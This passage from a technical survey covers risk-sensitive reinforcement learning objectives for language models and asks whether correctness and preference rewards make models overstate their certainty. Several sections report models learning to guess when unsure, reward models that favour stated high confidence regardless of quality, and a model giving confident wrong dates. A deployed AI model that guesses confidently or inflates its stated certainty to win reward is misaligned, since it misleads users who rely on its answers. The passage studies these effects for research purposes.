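The right $b$ depends on the units of the reward. Suppose a developer multiplies every payoff by ten and leaves $b$ at 0.5. The sure payment is then worth 10, while the gamble, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 100, scores 33. The change of scale alone has made the objective far more risk-seeking. To keep the same attitude to risk, the developer must divide $b$ by ten.

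On a single prompt, the trainer can use an ordinary policy gradient with $e^{bR}/b$ as the reward, because raising the average of this reward also raises $U_b$. With many prompts, the exact gradient divides each prompt's update by that prompt's average of $e^{bR}$, and the trainer needs several rollouts to estimate this average. With only one rollout, the estimate of $U_b$ is $\frac1b\log e^{bR}=R$, which is the risk-neutral reward.

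Training a strong attitude to risk takes many rollouts, because a few extreme rewards dominate the average of $e^{bR}$. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, estimating that average with a standard error of 10% takes about 28 rollouts when $b\sigma=0.5$ and about 5,400 when $b\sigma=2$.

Delétang and colleagues found a way to learn $U_b$ from one sample at a time. Their rule keeps a running estimate and moves it towards each new payoff. If $b$ is positive, it moves the estimate further for a payoff above it than for one equally far below. At $b=0.5$, a payoff one point above the estimate gets a weight of 1.24 and a payoff one point below gets 0.76. They proved that the estimate settles on $U_b$ if payoffs are normally distributed. With uniformly distributed payoffs, it settled on the wrong values, though these still rose with $b$.

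### Variance penalties and worst cases

A *mean-variance* objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, as in Markowitz's theory of investment portfolios. Its policy gradient gives each rollout the reward

$$R-\lambda(R-\mu)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the model's mean reward on that prompt. The trainer needs other rollouts on the same prompt to estimate $\mu$. If the only estimate of $\mu$ is the rollout's own reward, the penalty is always zero. Two independent rollouts are enough for an unbiased estimate of the variance (half their squared difference), but squaring makes outliers even more influential, so the updates are noisy.

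The mean-variance objective also penalizes returns above the mean. Suppose a gamble pays either 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its mean is 2 and its variance is 1. With $\lambda=2$ the gamble scores 0, while a sure payment of 1 scores 1. Training therefore steers the model towards the sure payment, although the gamble never pays less than that.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) avoids this problem by looking only at bad outcomes. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, which equals

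$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta-R,\,0)\Big].$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold that separates the worst share of outcomes from the rest. Once the trainer has an estimate of it, the expression in brackets can serve as the reward in an ordinary policy gradient. Every outcome above the threshold gets the same reward, and each point of shortfall below it lowers the reward by $1/\alpha$ points. One outcome per rollout is enough for an update, but few rollouts fall in the tail. At $\alpha=5\%$, about two thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain none from the tail.

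The table compares these objectives on a sure payment of 1.2 and two gambles. The first gamble pays 3 nine times in ten and loses 7 otherwise. The second pays 1 nine times in ten and 11 otherwise. Both gambles have a mean of 2 and a variance of 9.

| Objective | Sure 1.2 | Rare disaster | Rare jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential utility, $b=0.2$ | 1.2 | 2.55 | 3.47 |
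| Exponential utility, $b=-0.2$ | 1.2 | 0.53 | 1.45 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.2 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The variance penalty scores the two gambles the same and rejects both. Risk-averse exponential utility rejects the rare disaster and accepts the rare jackpot. CVaR ignores the jackpot because it lies outside the worst 20% of outcomes. Exponential utility or CVaR therefore suits a developer mainly worried about disasters better than a variance penalty does.

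### Exponentiating before averaging

Exponential utility can also enter training unintentionally, through some treatments of control as probabilistic inference. These treatments turn the choice of an action into a question about evidence. They imagine an event called "success", whose probability is proportional to $e^R$, and ask which actions are likely given that success occurred. If the model initially takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$, Bayes' rule gives

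$$p(a\mid\text{success})\propto \pi_0(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R}\mid a\big].$$

If each action has a fixed reward, this is a reasonable way to make better actions more likely. If the reward depends on luck, the formula ranks actions by exponential utility with $b=1$. The gamble with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 scores 1.3, more than a sure 1. Starting from an even split between the two, the model ends up gambling 57% of the time.

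The mistake is the same as in filtering on success and asking for a high return: assuming success changes the estimate of luck as well as the choice of actions. Under that assumption, the gamble's average payoff appears to be 1.8, and the model acts as if it would receive that average.

The remedy is to update only the action probabilities and leave the odds of the environment alone. Each action is then weighted by $e^{\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]}$, the exponential of its *expected* reward, and the model gambles 45% of the time. The same policy maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, which is the usual RLHF objective, so ordinary RLHF is risk-neutral in this respect.

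The problem is more likely when a developer fine-tunes a model on logged attempts and weights each attempt by the exponential of its realised return. Averaging 16 independent outcomes of the same action before taking the exponential would cut the gamble's bonus from 0.5 to 0.03.

### Pass@k and the case for exploration

Sometimes a developer wants a model to seek variance. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is *best-of-k*, the average of the highest reward among $k$ attempts.

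Suppose a model faces two kinds of problem that it can't tell apart. Method A solves only the first kind, which makes up 60% of problems, and method B solves only the second. A model that always uses A has a pass@1 of 60%, and a second attempt doesn't help. A model that uses A in 60% of its attempts and B in the rest has a pass@1 of only 52% but a pass@2 of 76%. If the user can check answers and keep a correct one, the second model is more useful.

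Ordinary training tends to produce the first kind of model. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that this training concentrates on solutions the model already favoured, so pass@1 improves while pass@k stagnates or falls.

Training directly on pass@k can almost stop a model from learning from problems it still gets wrong in half of its attempts. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=8$, the slope is 5.6 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time but only 0.06 on one it solves half the time.

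Jiang and colleagues used exponential utility instead, in a method called risk-sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO). It does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $N$ is

$$\frac1b\left(\frac{e^{b r_i}}{\frac1N\sum_j e^{b r_j}}-1\right).$$

In a group of eight with one success and $b=2$, the success has an advantage of 1.55, compared with 0.875 when the trainer only subtracts the group mean. If the group instead has one failure, the failure's advantage is −0.42 rather than −0.875. Training therefore gives more weight to rare successes and less to rare failures.

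With pass/fail rewards, this changes the relative weight of prompts, but a higher chance $p$ of solving a prompt is still always better. The objective for each prompt is $\frac1b\log\big(1+(e^b-1)p\big)$, which rises with $p$. At $b=2$, its slope falls from 3.2 for a problem the model almost never solves to 0.43 for one it almost always solves, so easy problems still contribute.

With graded rewards, this training method can also strengthen a rare good solution relative to a common mediocre one. In the earlier example of a steady method that earns 0.8 and a rarer, bolder one that earns 1, the ordinary updates are 0.153 for the steady method and 0.036 for the bolder one. With $b=8$ and fixed rewards, they are 0.031 and 0.050, so the bolder method gains faster.

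Jiang and colleagues saw this effect in a test with 100 options, where training started near an option worth 0.6 and the best option was worth 1. Runs with $b$ below 4 stayed at 0.6, and runs with $b$ of 4 or more found the best option. Jiang and colleagues also proved that raising $b$ beyond some point slows progress towards the best option.

They then trained five language models on mathematics. The table gives average percentages over six benchmarks for three of them.

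| Model | Untrained: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 | RS-GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by three to five points with little or no loss of average accuracy. One rival pass@k method reached a higher pass@32 on the 7-billion-parameter model, 51.0%, but its pass@1 was only 26.2%. RS-GRPO did lose some accuracy on easy problems. The smallest model's pass@1 on MATH-500 fell from 80.2% to 78.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter model was less reliable on some problems that it had solved every time after GRPO. The method is also limited as a way to discover new solutions, since with hundreds of attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did no better after RS-GRPO than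 before any training.

### When the variance comes from the environment

Mathematics suits this approach because the answer is fixed. All the variance in reward comes from differences between the model's attempts, and seeking it means trying different ideas. When the environment adds luck, the variance of the reward has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid y]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid y)\big].$$

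Rewards vary partly because responses $y$ differ in average quality and partly because of luck. For normal rewards, exponential utility gives the same bonus for both kinds of variation, but only the differences in quality help a model find better ideas.

In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble with a 40% chance of a reward of 1, the ordinary expected gradient towards the gamble was −0.025 from an even split. Under RS-GRPO's objective at $b=2$, the gamble scores 0.63, so the expected gradient becomes +0.033. Training with any $b$ above 0.81 makes the model more likely to gamble in this example. Jiang and colleagues recommend $b=2$ for mathematics, but a developer who used that setting for a trading task could train the model to take bad gambles.

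Luck also causes RS-GRPO to put some of its extra weight on the wrong hard prompts. A prompt may have a 5% success rate because it needs an idea the model rarely has, or because success is a matter of chance. RS-GRPO gives both kinds of prompt the same extra weight, though the model has nothing to discover on the second kind.

Best-of-k training suits tasks where the user can choose among attempts after seeing the results. A programmer can run eight programs against a test suite and keep one that passes. If each program independently has a 40% chance of passing, at least one passes 98% of the time. An investor who makes eight trades can't discard the losing ones, so their return is the average of all eight.

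A trainer who wants variety without gambling can average several outcomes of each response first, then apply the exponential:

$$\frac1b\log\mathbb{E}_y\Big[e^{\,b\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid y]}\Big].$$

This still favours a model that occasionally has an excellent idea, but it gives no bonus for luck. The trainer must observe several outcomes of the same response, though, and with only a few, some of the bonus for luck remains.

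### Avoiding a model's worst responses

Most work on risk-averse language models concerns a different kind of variance, where the same prompt can produce a good answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A good average can hide the harmful answers. Earlier methods applied CVaR to this problem at a fixed level, so a developer had to train a new model for each degree of caution.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes the level $\alpha$ as an input. During training, the algorithm draws a prompt and a level, samples several responses, and applies the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model before scoring them with the CVaR reward described above. A second network learns the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and level. The level also controls how the model mixes five small sets of extra parameters,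 which add about 1% to its size. Training takes about 8% longer. Writing the level into the prompt instead gave weaker control.

Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. They trained it at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. The table compares it with models trained at one fixed level by an earlier method. Higher scores are better on both tasks.

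| Task and responses scored | Fixed at worst 10% | Fixed at worst 90% | Risk-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

As expected, on film reviews the cautious fixed model did much better on its worst responses but scored 0.10 lower on the broader measure. The size of this drop is uncertain because scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. On harmlessness, the cautious model did better on both measures. The risk-conditioned model matched the better fixed model in every row because the user can change its risk level to suit the task.

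Liu and colleagues point out that there is no accepted way to choose the level for a given use, and that a user could deliberately turn caution down. They recommend limiting users to a tested range in high-stakes settings. Their graders give each response a fixed score, so the experiments don't show how the model would handle a gamble whose outcome depends on the environment.

Variance can also come from raters who disagree about a response. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. The trainer averages $-e^{-\lambda r}$, a risk-averse exponential utility, over that range. Suppose half of raters give a response 0.9 and half give it 0.1. With $\lambda=4$, the response counts the same as one that everyone rates 0.26, well below its average of 0.5.

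In Dorka's test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the risk-averse reward improved the predicted scores between the 5th and 25th percentiles and left the expected score about the same. But these scores came from the reward model that guided the training, so the test can't show whether people would find fewer responses objectionable.

### Caution about uncertain reward models

A reward model can also be wrong about a response, whatever people think of it. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024, revised October 2026), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan built ten reward models with the same design and training data. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. Across four sets of test questions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the ten scores for a good answer was between 3.8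 and 5.1, a standard deviation of about two points.

Much of this disagreement is harmless. If one reward model gives every response two points more than another, the baseline removes the difference. The gap between a good and a bad answer to the same question varied less, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat questions and 0.09 on reasoning questions. But the ten models were small scoring layers on top of one shared network. Any mistake in that network affects all ten, so it would not show up as disagreement between them.

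Trainers commonly use the disagreement in one of two ways. The first is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the reward, which lowers the score of every uncertain response. Banerjee and colleagues instead subtract a baseline from the reward and divide the result by the variance. An uncertain response then gets a small update in either direction, so the model stays close to its original behaviour where the reward is unreliable. For example, a response that scores 2 above the baseline with a variance of 4 gets an adjusted reward of 0.5, while one that scores 1 above it with a variance of 0.5 gets an adjusted reward of 2.

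Unlike GRPO's spread normalisation, this division uses the variance from the other reward models in the ensemble, so the variance doesn't depend on the random error in the score that the trainer divides.

Banerjee and colleagues trained two language models with PPO and measured how often training made the model worse, according to a separate reward model used as the ground truth. The table gives results for policies that stayed very close to the starting model and for those allowed to move further from it.

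| Training reward | Pythia-1.4B: close / further | Qwen2.5-7B: close / further |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 15.5% / 37.8% | 27.7% / 64.3% |
| Reward minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% / 37.2% | 26.7% / 62.3% |
| Centred reward divided by variance | 14.8% / 24.7% | 7.0% / 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance made almost no difference, but dividing by it greatly reduced the risk for the larger model. The benefit would probably be smaller with a better reward model. The individual reward models in this experiment agreed with human preferences on only 58.6% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so plain training had a poor signal.

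The ensemble also has to be large enough to estimate the variance. In a simulation with known rewards, dividing by a variance estimated from five reward models reduced the risk of ending up worse from 3.4% to 2.3%. With three, it raised the risk to 5.2%.

The evidence on average performance comes from a related experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model was multiplied by the variance. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward model, the researchers trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. The average reward did not differ significantly between the methods in any combination. In every combination, fewer policies ended up worse than the starting model with this method than with PPO. The share was 5% instead of 29% in one of the best cases,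 and 41% instead of 48% in one of the weakest.

The lack of a measurable loss from holding the model back on uncertain responses is only weakly reassuring, because ordinary training had gained so little. With Mistral-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader, 36% of ordinary policies scored below the starting model, and the standard deviation between policies was 0.42 points. If the rewards were roughly normally distributed, the average gain was only about 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 100. The loss could be larger where a reward model is accurate enough to produce large gains.

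None of these ensemble methods makes a model cautious about gambles with well-known odds. For a lottery of this kind, the disagreement between ten good reward models about its average value will be close to zero, however widely the payoffs vary. A developer who wants the model to avoid such gambles has to apply a risk-averse objective to the payoffs themselves.

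## Whether correctness and preference rewards make models overstate certainty

Models can become overconfident even when their rewards contain no noise. Researchers have reported worse calibration after training on mathematics problems, which have fixed answers, and after training with frozen reward models, which always give the same response the same score. Whether noise causes the overconfidence depends on what is rewarded and which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

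### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares GPT-4 before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant and usually includes RLHF. OpenAI gave both versions multiple-choice exam questions and plotted the probability the model assigned to each letter, A to D, against how often that letter was correct. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. The plots don't show which step of post-training caused the change.

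The earlier version was well calibrated because pretraining uses the log score, a proper scoring rule. It scores a model by the log of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a certain word follows 70% of similar passages, the model scores best by giving that word a probability of 70%. Each passage in the training text has only one continuation, so the model learns these probabilities from single outcomes. Pretraining is therefore large-scale evidence that single, partly random outcomes can teach calibrated probabilities.

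*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from single words to whole answers. Suppose that when 70% of a model's sampled responses agree on an answer, the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making the most common answer less likely on all such questions, so pretraining should produce that change if it is easy to learn. This argument depends on the log score, so it gives no reason to expect calibration from a model trained to maximise some other reward, though such a model could still be calibrated.

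Nakkiran and colleagues then ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Among the Mistral-7B models, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further by *direct preference optimization* (DPO) was not. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

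Much of the lost calibration is easy to recover. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO-trained model had a calibration error of 0.195. Temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities, cut this to 0.113, and extra fine-tuning cut it to 0.024. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 wrote out were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. So the distorted letter probabilities in OpenAI's plot don't show that GPT-4 would have overstated its certainty as much if asked how sure it was.

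### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Preference training can also affect what a model writes about its own certainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The two models trained on preferences, one with PPO and one with DPO, gave mostly high ratings. Their counterparts without preference training used more of the scale.

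To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested the models that supply the reward. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test in which one response of each pair is known to be better, and added a line stating a confidence score. They drew the score at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so it carried no information about the response. They also told the reward model that the user had asked for a confidence score.

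ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, scored the high-confidence copy of a good response higher than the low-confidence copy 2,884 times and lower 89 times. For the worse responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374. The table shows these results as percentages, along with those for Tulu-2-DPO, a DPO-trained model that can also score responses.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Worse response preferred, no confidence stated | 8% | 25% |
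| High confidence preferred, same good response | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence preferred, same worse response | 87% | 59% |
| Worse response with high confidence preferred to good response with low confidence | 59% | 36% |

The last row shows that ArmoRM picked the worse response in 8% of pairs without the confidence lines, and in 59% when the lines contained random numbers. Preferring high confidence on a worse response isn't always a mistake, because the response may still be correct. But a reward model that favoured only justified confidence would prefer high confidence much more often on good responses than on worse ones. The difference was only 10 percentage points for ArmoRM and about 1 for Tulu-2-DPO.

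Ordinary training prompts seldom ask for a rating, so the test doesn't show how much this bias contributes to overconfidence in practice. An experiment by Leng and colleagues suggests that it does contribute. They fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones, then used it to train Llama3-8B. On school mathematics, ECE was 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary PPO, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. They also added training prompts that asked for a rating, which may explain part of the improvement.

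The overconfidence comes from bias rather than noise. The reward model adds a similar bonus for confidence each time, so collecting more rollouts only makes the push towards confident wording more reliable. Random disagreement between the people who labelled the training pairs would weaken the reward model's preferences, but it wouldn't by itself favour a confidence score of 9 over a 2.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it.

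### What changes under correctness rewards

With RLVR, no reward model scores the wording. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO, with the model's long-reasoning mode off. During training, its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five sets of test problems. Overconfidence error is their version of ECE for bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

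| Measure | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Token probability: ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token probability: overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Token probability: AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Written confidence: ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Written confidence: overconfidence error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Written confidence: AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that RLVR worsens overconfidence. Token-based confidence rose by about 10 percentage points and accuracy by 11, so the average gap between them hardly changed. Overconfidence error rose for token probabilities but fell for written confidence, and ECE fell for both. The clearest deterioration was in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After training, written confidence did this barely better than chance.

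The reported overconfidence error after training is 0.362, which is larger than the ECE of 0.248. The published formula doesn't allow this, because it adds up only some of the gaps that make up ECE. The most likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, overconfident answers became more overconfident, but there may have been fewer of them.

The definition of token-based confidence is also unclear. Ma and colleagues describe it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A 500-token solution in which each token has a probability of 99% would then have a confidence below 1%, so averages near 0.9 suggest a per-token average or a shorter stretch of text. In either case, such numbers measure how likely the text is rather than how likely the answer is to be correct, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond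 Verbalized Confidence*.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, largely from Amazon's cloud division AWS, compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation, and measured the probability of the single token that states the decision. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent. XSTest is a moderation test that they didn't use for training.

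| Test and model size | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| Content moderation, 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| XSTest, 8B | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

These models were already overconfident before GRPO, which lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test, mostly because accuracy rose. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, that gives an average confidence of about 97% before GRPO and 98% after, compared with 76% after supervised fine-tuning.

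*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. It also notes that Qwen3 models have already been trained with GRPO when they are released. The "before" results in these studies therefore come from models that had already been post-trained, and reinforcement learning might look worse in a comparison with a purely pretrained model.

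The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also imperfect, because Yaldiz and colleagues' supervised models state a decision immediately, while the GRPO models reason first and have usually reached a conclusion before the decision token. To test whether that reasoning determines the decision, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced it with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer. The decision switched to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token still had a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore mostly reflects how clearly the preceding text states a conclusion.

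This also helps explain why GRPO didn't correct the problem. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models. In at least 94% of the responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. Training could make some responses more common, but almost none had a moderate decision probability to begin with.

### When a sharp answer is not a false belief

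In RLVR, the reward on a prompt is highest when all the probability falls on correct responses, however it is divided among them. A model that splits its attempts evenly between two valid solutions scores 1 every time, so the objective does not favour dropping either. Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that the best policy puts all the probability on a single correct response, which they offer as a theoretical reason to expect overconfidence. Their own detailed proof shows that any mix of correct responses earns the same maximum reward. In practice, chance can still make one solution dominate, as in Geodesic's model of early lock-in.

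There is a better argument for sharp answers, and it starts from ignorance. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart. The answer is A for 50% of them, B for 30% and C for 20%. If the model gives answer $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and $p_k$ is the share of questions for which $k$ is correct, a correctness reward and the log score average

$$\sum_k p_k\,\pi_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k p_k\log\pi_k.$$

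The log score is highest when the model answers in the true proportions, 50:30:20, but the correctness reward is highest when it always answers A. Always answering A is right 50% of the time, compared with 38% for answering in the true proportions.

An ordinary policy gradient pushes a model towards always giving its most common answer, even if the model starts out calibrated. If it answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, matching how often each is correct, the expected updates to their raw scores are +0.060, −0.024 and −0.036. A therefore becomes more common until the model hardly ever gives another answer. This happens even when the grader is accurate, there is no spread normalisation, and each question has a fixed correct answer.

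Always answering A is the best choice under this reward, even though an evaluator who reads token probabilities would measure 100% confidence and 50% accuracy. If the model also writes "I'm 50% sure", it reports its uncertainty correctly. The model overstates its certainty only if the user reads the answer's probability as the model's confidence, or if the written confidence rises too.

A correctness reward has no systematic direct effect on a confidence that the model states after its answer. Once the model has answered, the reward is the same whether it adds "60%" or "99%", so the expected gradient for the number is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Training can still change the number indirectly, because the same parameters produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. A confidence stated before the answer could affect the reward, because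 confident opening words could lead to better or worse reasoning.

The correctness reward doesn't remove overconfidence that a model already has. Fan and colleagues found that written confidence clustered on a few values before training, often with the same value for right and wrong answers, and that GRPO didn't spread the values out.

Concentrating a model's answers on one choice can improve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong. Suppose 60% of attempts agree on an answer that is right 98% of the time. If training raises agreement to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 38 percentage points to 3. If the most common answer is right only 40% of the time, as might happen on harder problems,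 the same change widens the gap from 20 points to 55. In their tests, post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set of problems.

### Guessing costs nothing

A correctness reward encourages a model to answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this grader, any guess that has a chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance.

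The same arithmetic applies during training. If a model guesses with probability $g$ and a guess is right with probability $p$, the expected gradient towards guessing is $g(1-g)p$. With $g=0.5$ and $p=0.05$, it is 0.0125. The gradient is small when a guess is unlikely to be right, but it is never negative.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer. They argue that developers perpetuate confident falsehoods by optimising models for such tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning worsens calibration, and likewise attributes this to rewards that don't penalise guessing.

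A model can assert an answer that its own samples don't support, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Comparing the samples would have revealed the uncertainty, but a user who asked once would have seen a date with no warning. By contrast, the model that always answers A and correctly says it is 50% sure reports uncertainty that its samples don't show.

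A model rewarded for guessing can sometimes state its doubts without losing reward. If a grader checks only the final answer, "probably 3 July, but I'm guessing" earns as much as "3 July". A grader that marks hedged answers as wrong would discourage the model from saying it is guessing. Penalties for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile, and the next section compares ways to set them.

### What noise adds

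None of these effects requires noisy outcomes. Noise alone also isn't enough to cause overconfidence, since Bereket and Leskovec's models learned accurate probabilities from single random outcomes except when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

Noise limits how far a model's accuracy can rise to match its confidence. In the example with answers A, B and C, a better model might learn to tell the questions apart and answer all of them correctly, which would make a token probability of 100% accurate. But if an event has a 70% chance of happening, training can't make "yes" right more than 70% of the time. A model rewarded only for correct yes-or-no answers learns to say "yes" every time, so its token probability ends up 30 points too high.

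Noise in the grader can also strengthen the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade some benchmarks and may occasionally accept a wrong answer. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers but never gives credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores $0.05+0.95\times0.10=0.145$ on average, nearly three times the 0.05 it would score with a perfect grader.

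A third possibility is that noise in the information a model reads affects its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows each version's average confidence on questions that all three answered incorrectly, so lower is better.

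| Tool and question set | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used code. Training continued both trends. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the search results, since a code interpreter gives exact feedback while a search engine may return irrelevant or misleading text. A search can easily return a passage that seems to support a wrong answer, whereas a crashed program gives the model a reason to doubt its work.

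But the search and code models also worked on different kinds of question and had different training recipes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. That would require varying the quality of the search results while keeping the questions and training the same. Noisy search results also differ from the noise in a lucky trade, because the search model's reward came from comparing its answer with a fixed key. The results do suggest that training for correct answers has no single effect on written confidence, and that the evidence the model sees along the way matters too.

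### Better confidence from longer reasoning

Models trained to reason at length often state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. All the models had about 32 billion parameters and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

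The table gives results for three of these pairs on two sets of factual questions, where long reasoning does little to improve accuracy. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary model and the second for the reasoning model.

| Model pair | TriviaQA: ECE | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct / R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.297 / 0.195 | 51.7% / 49.1% |
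| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.084 / 0.029 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 64.0% / 57.0% |
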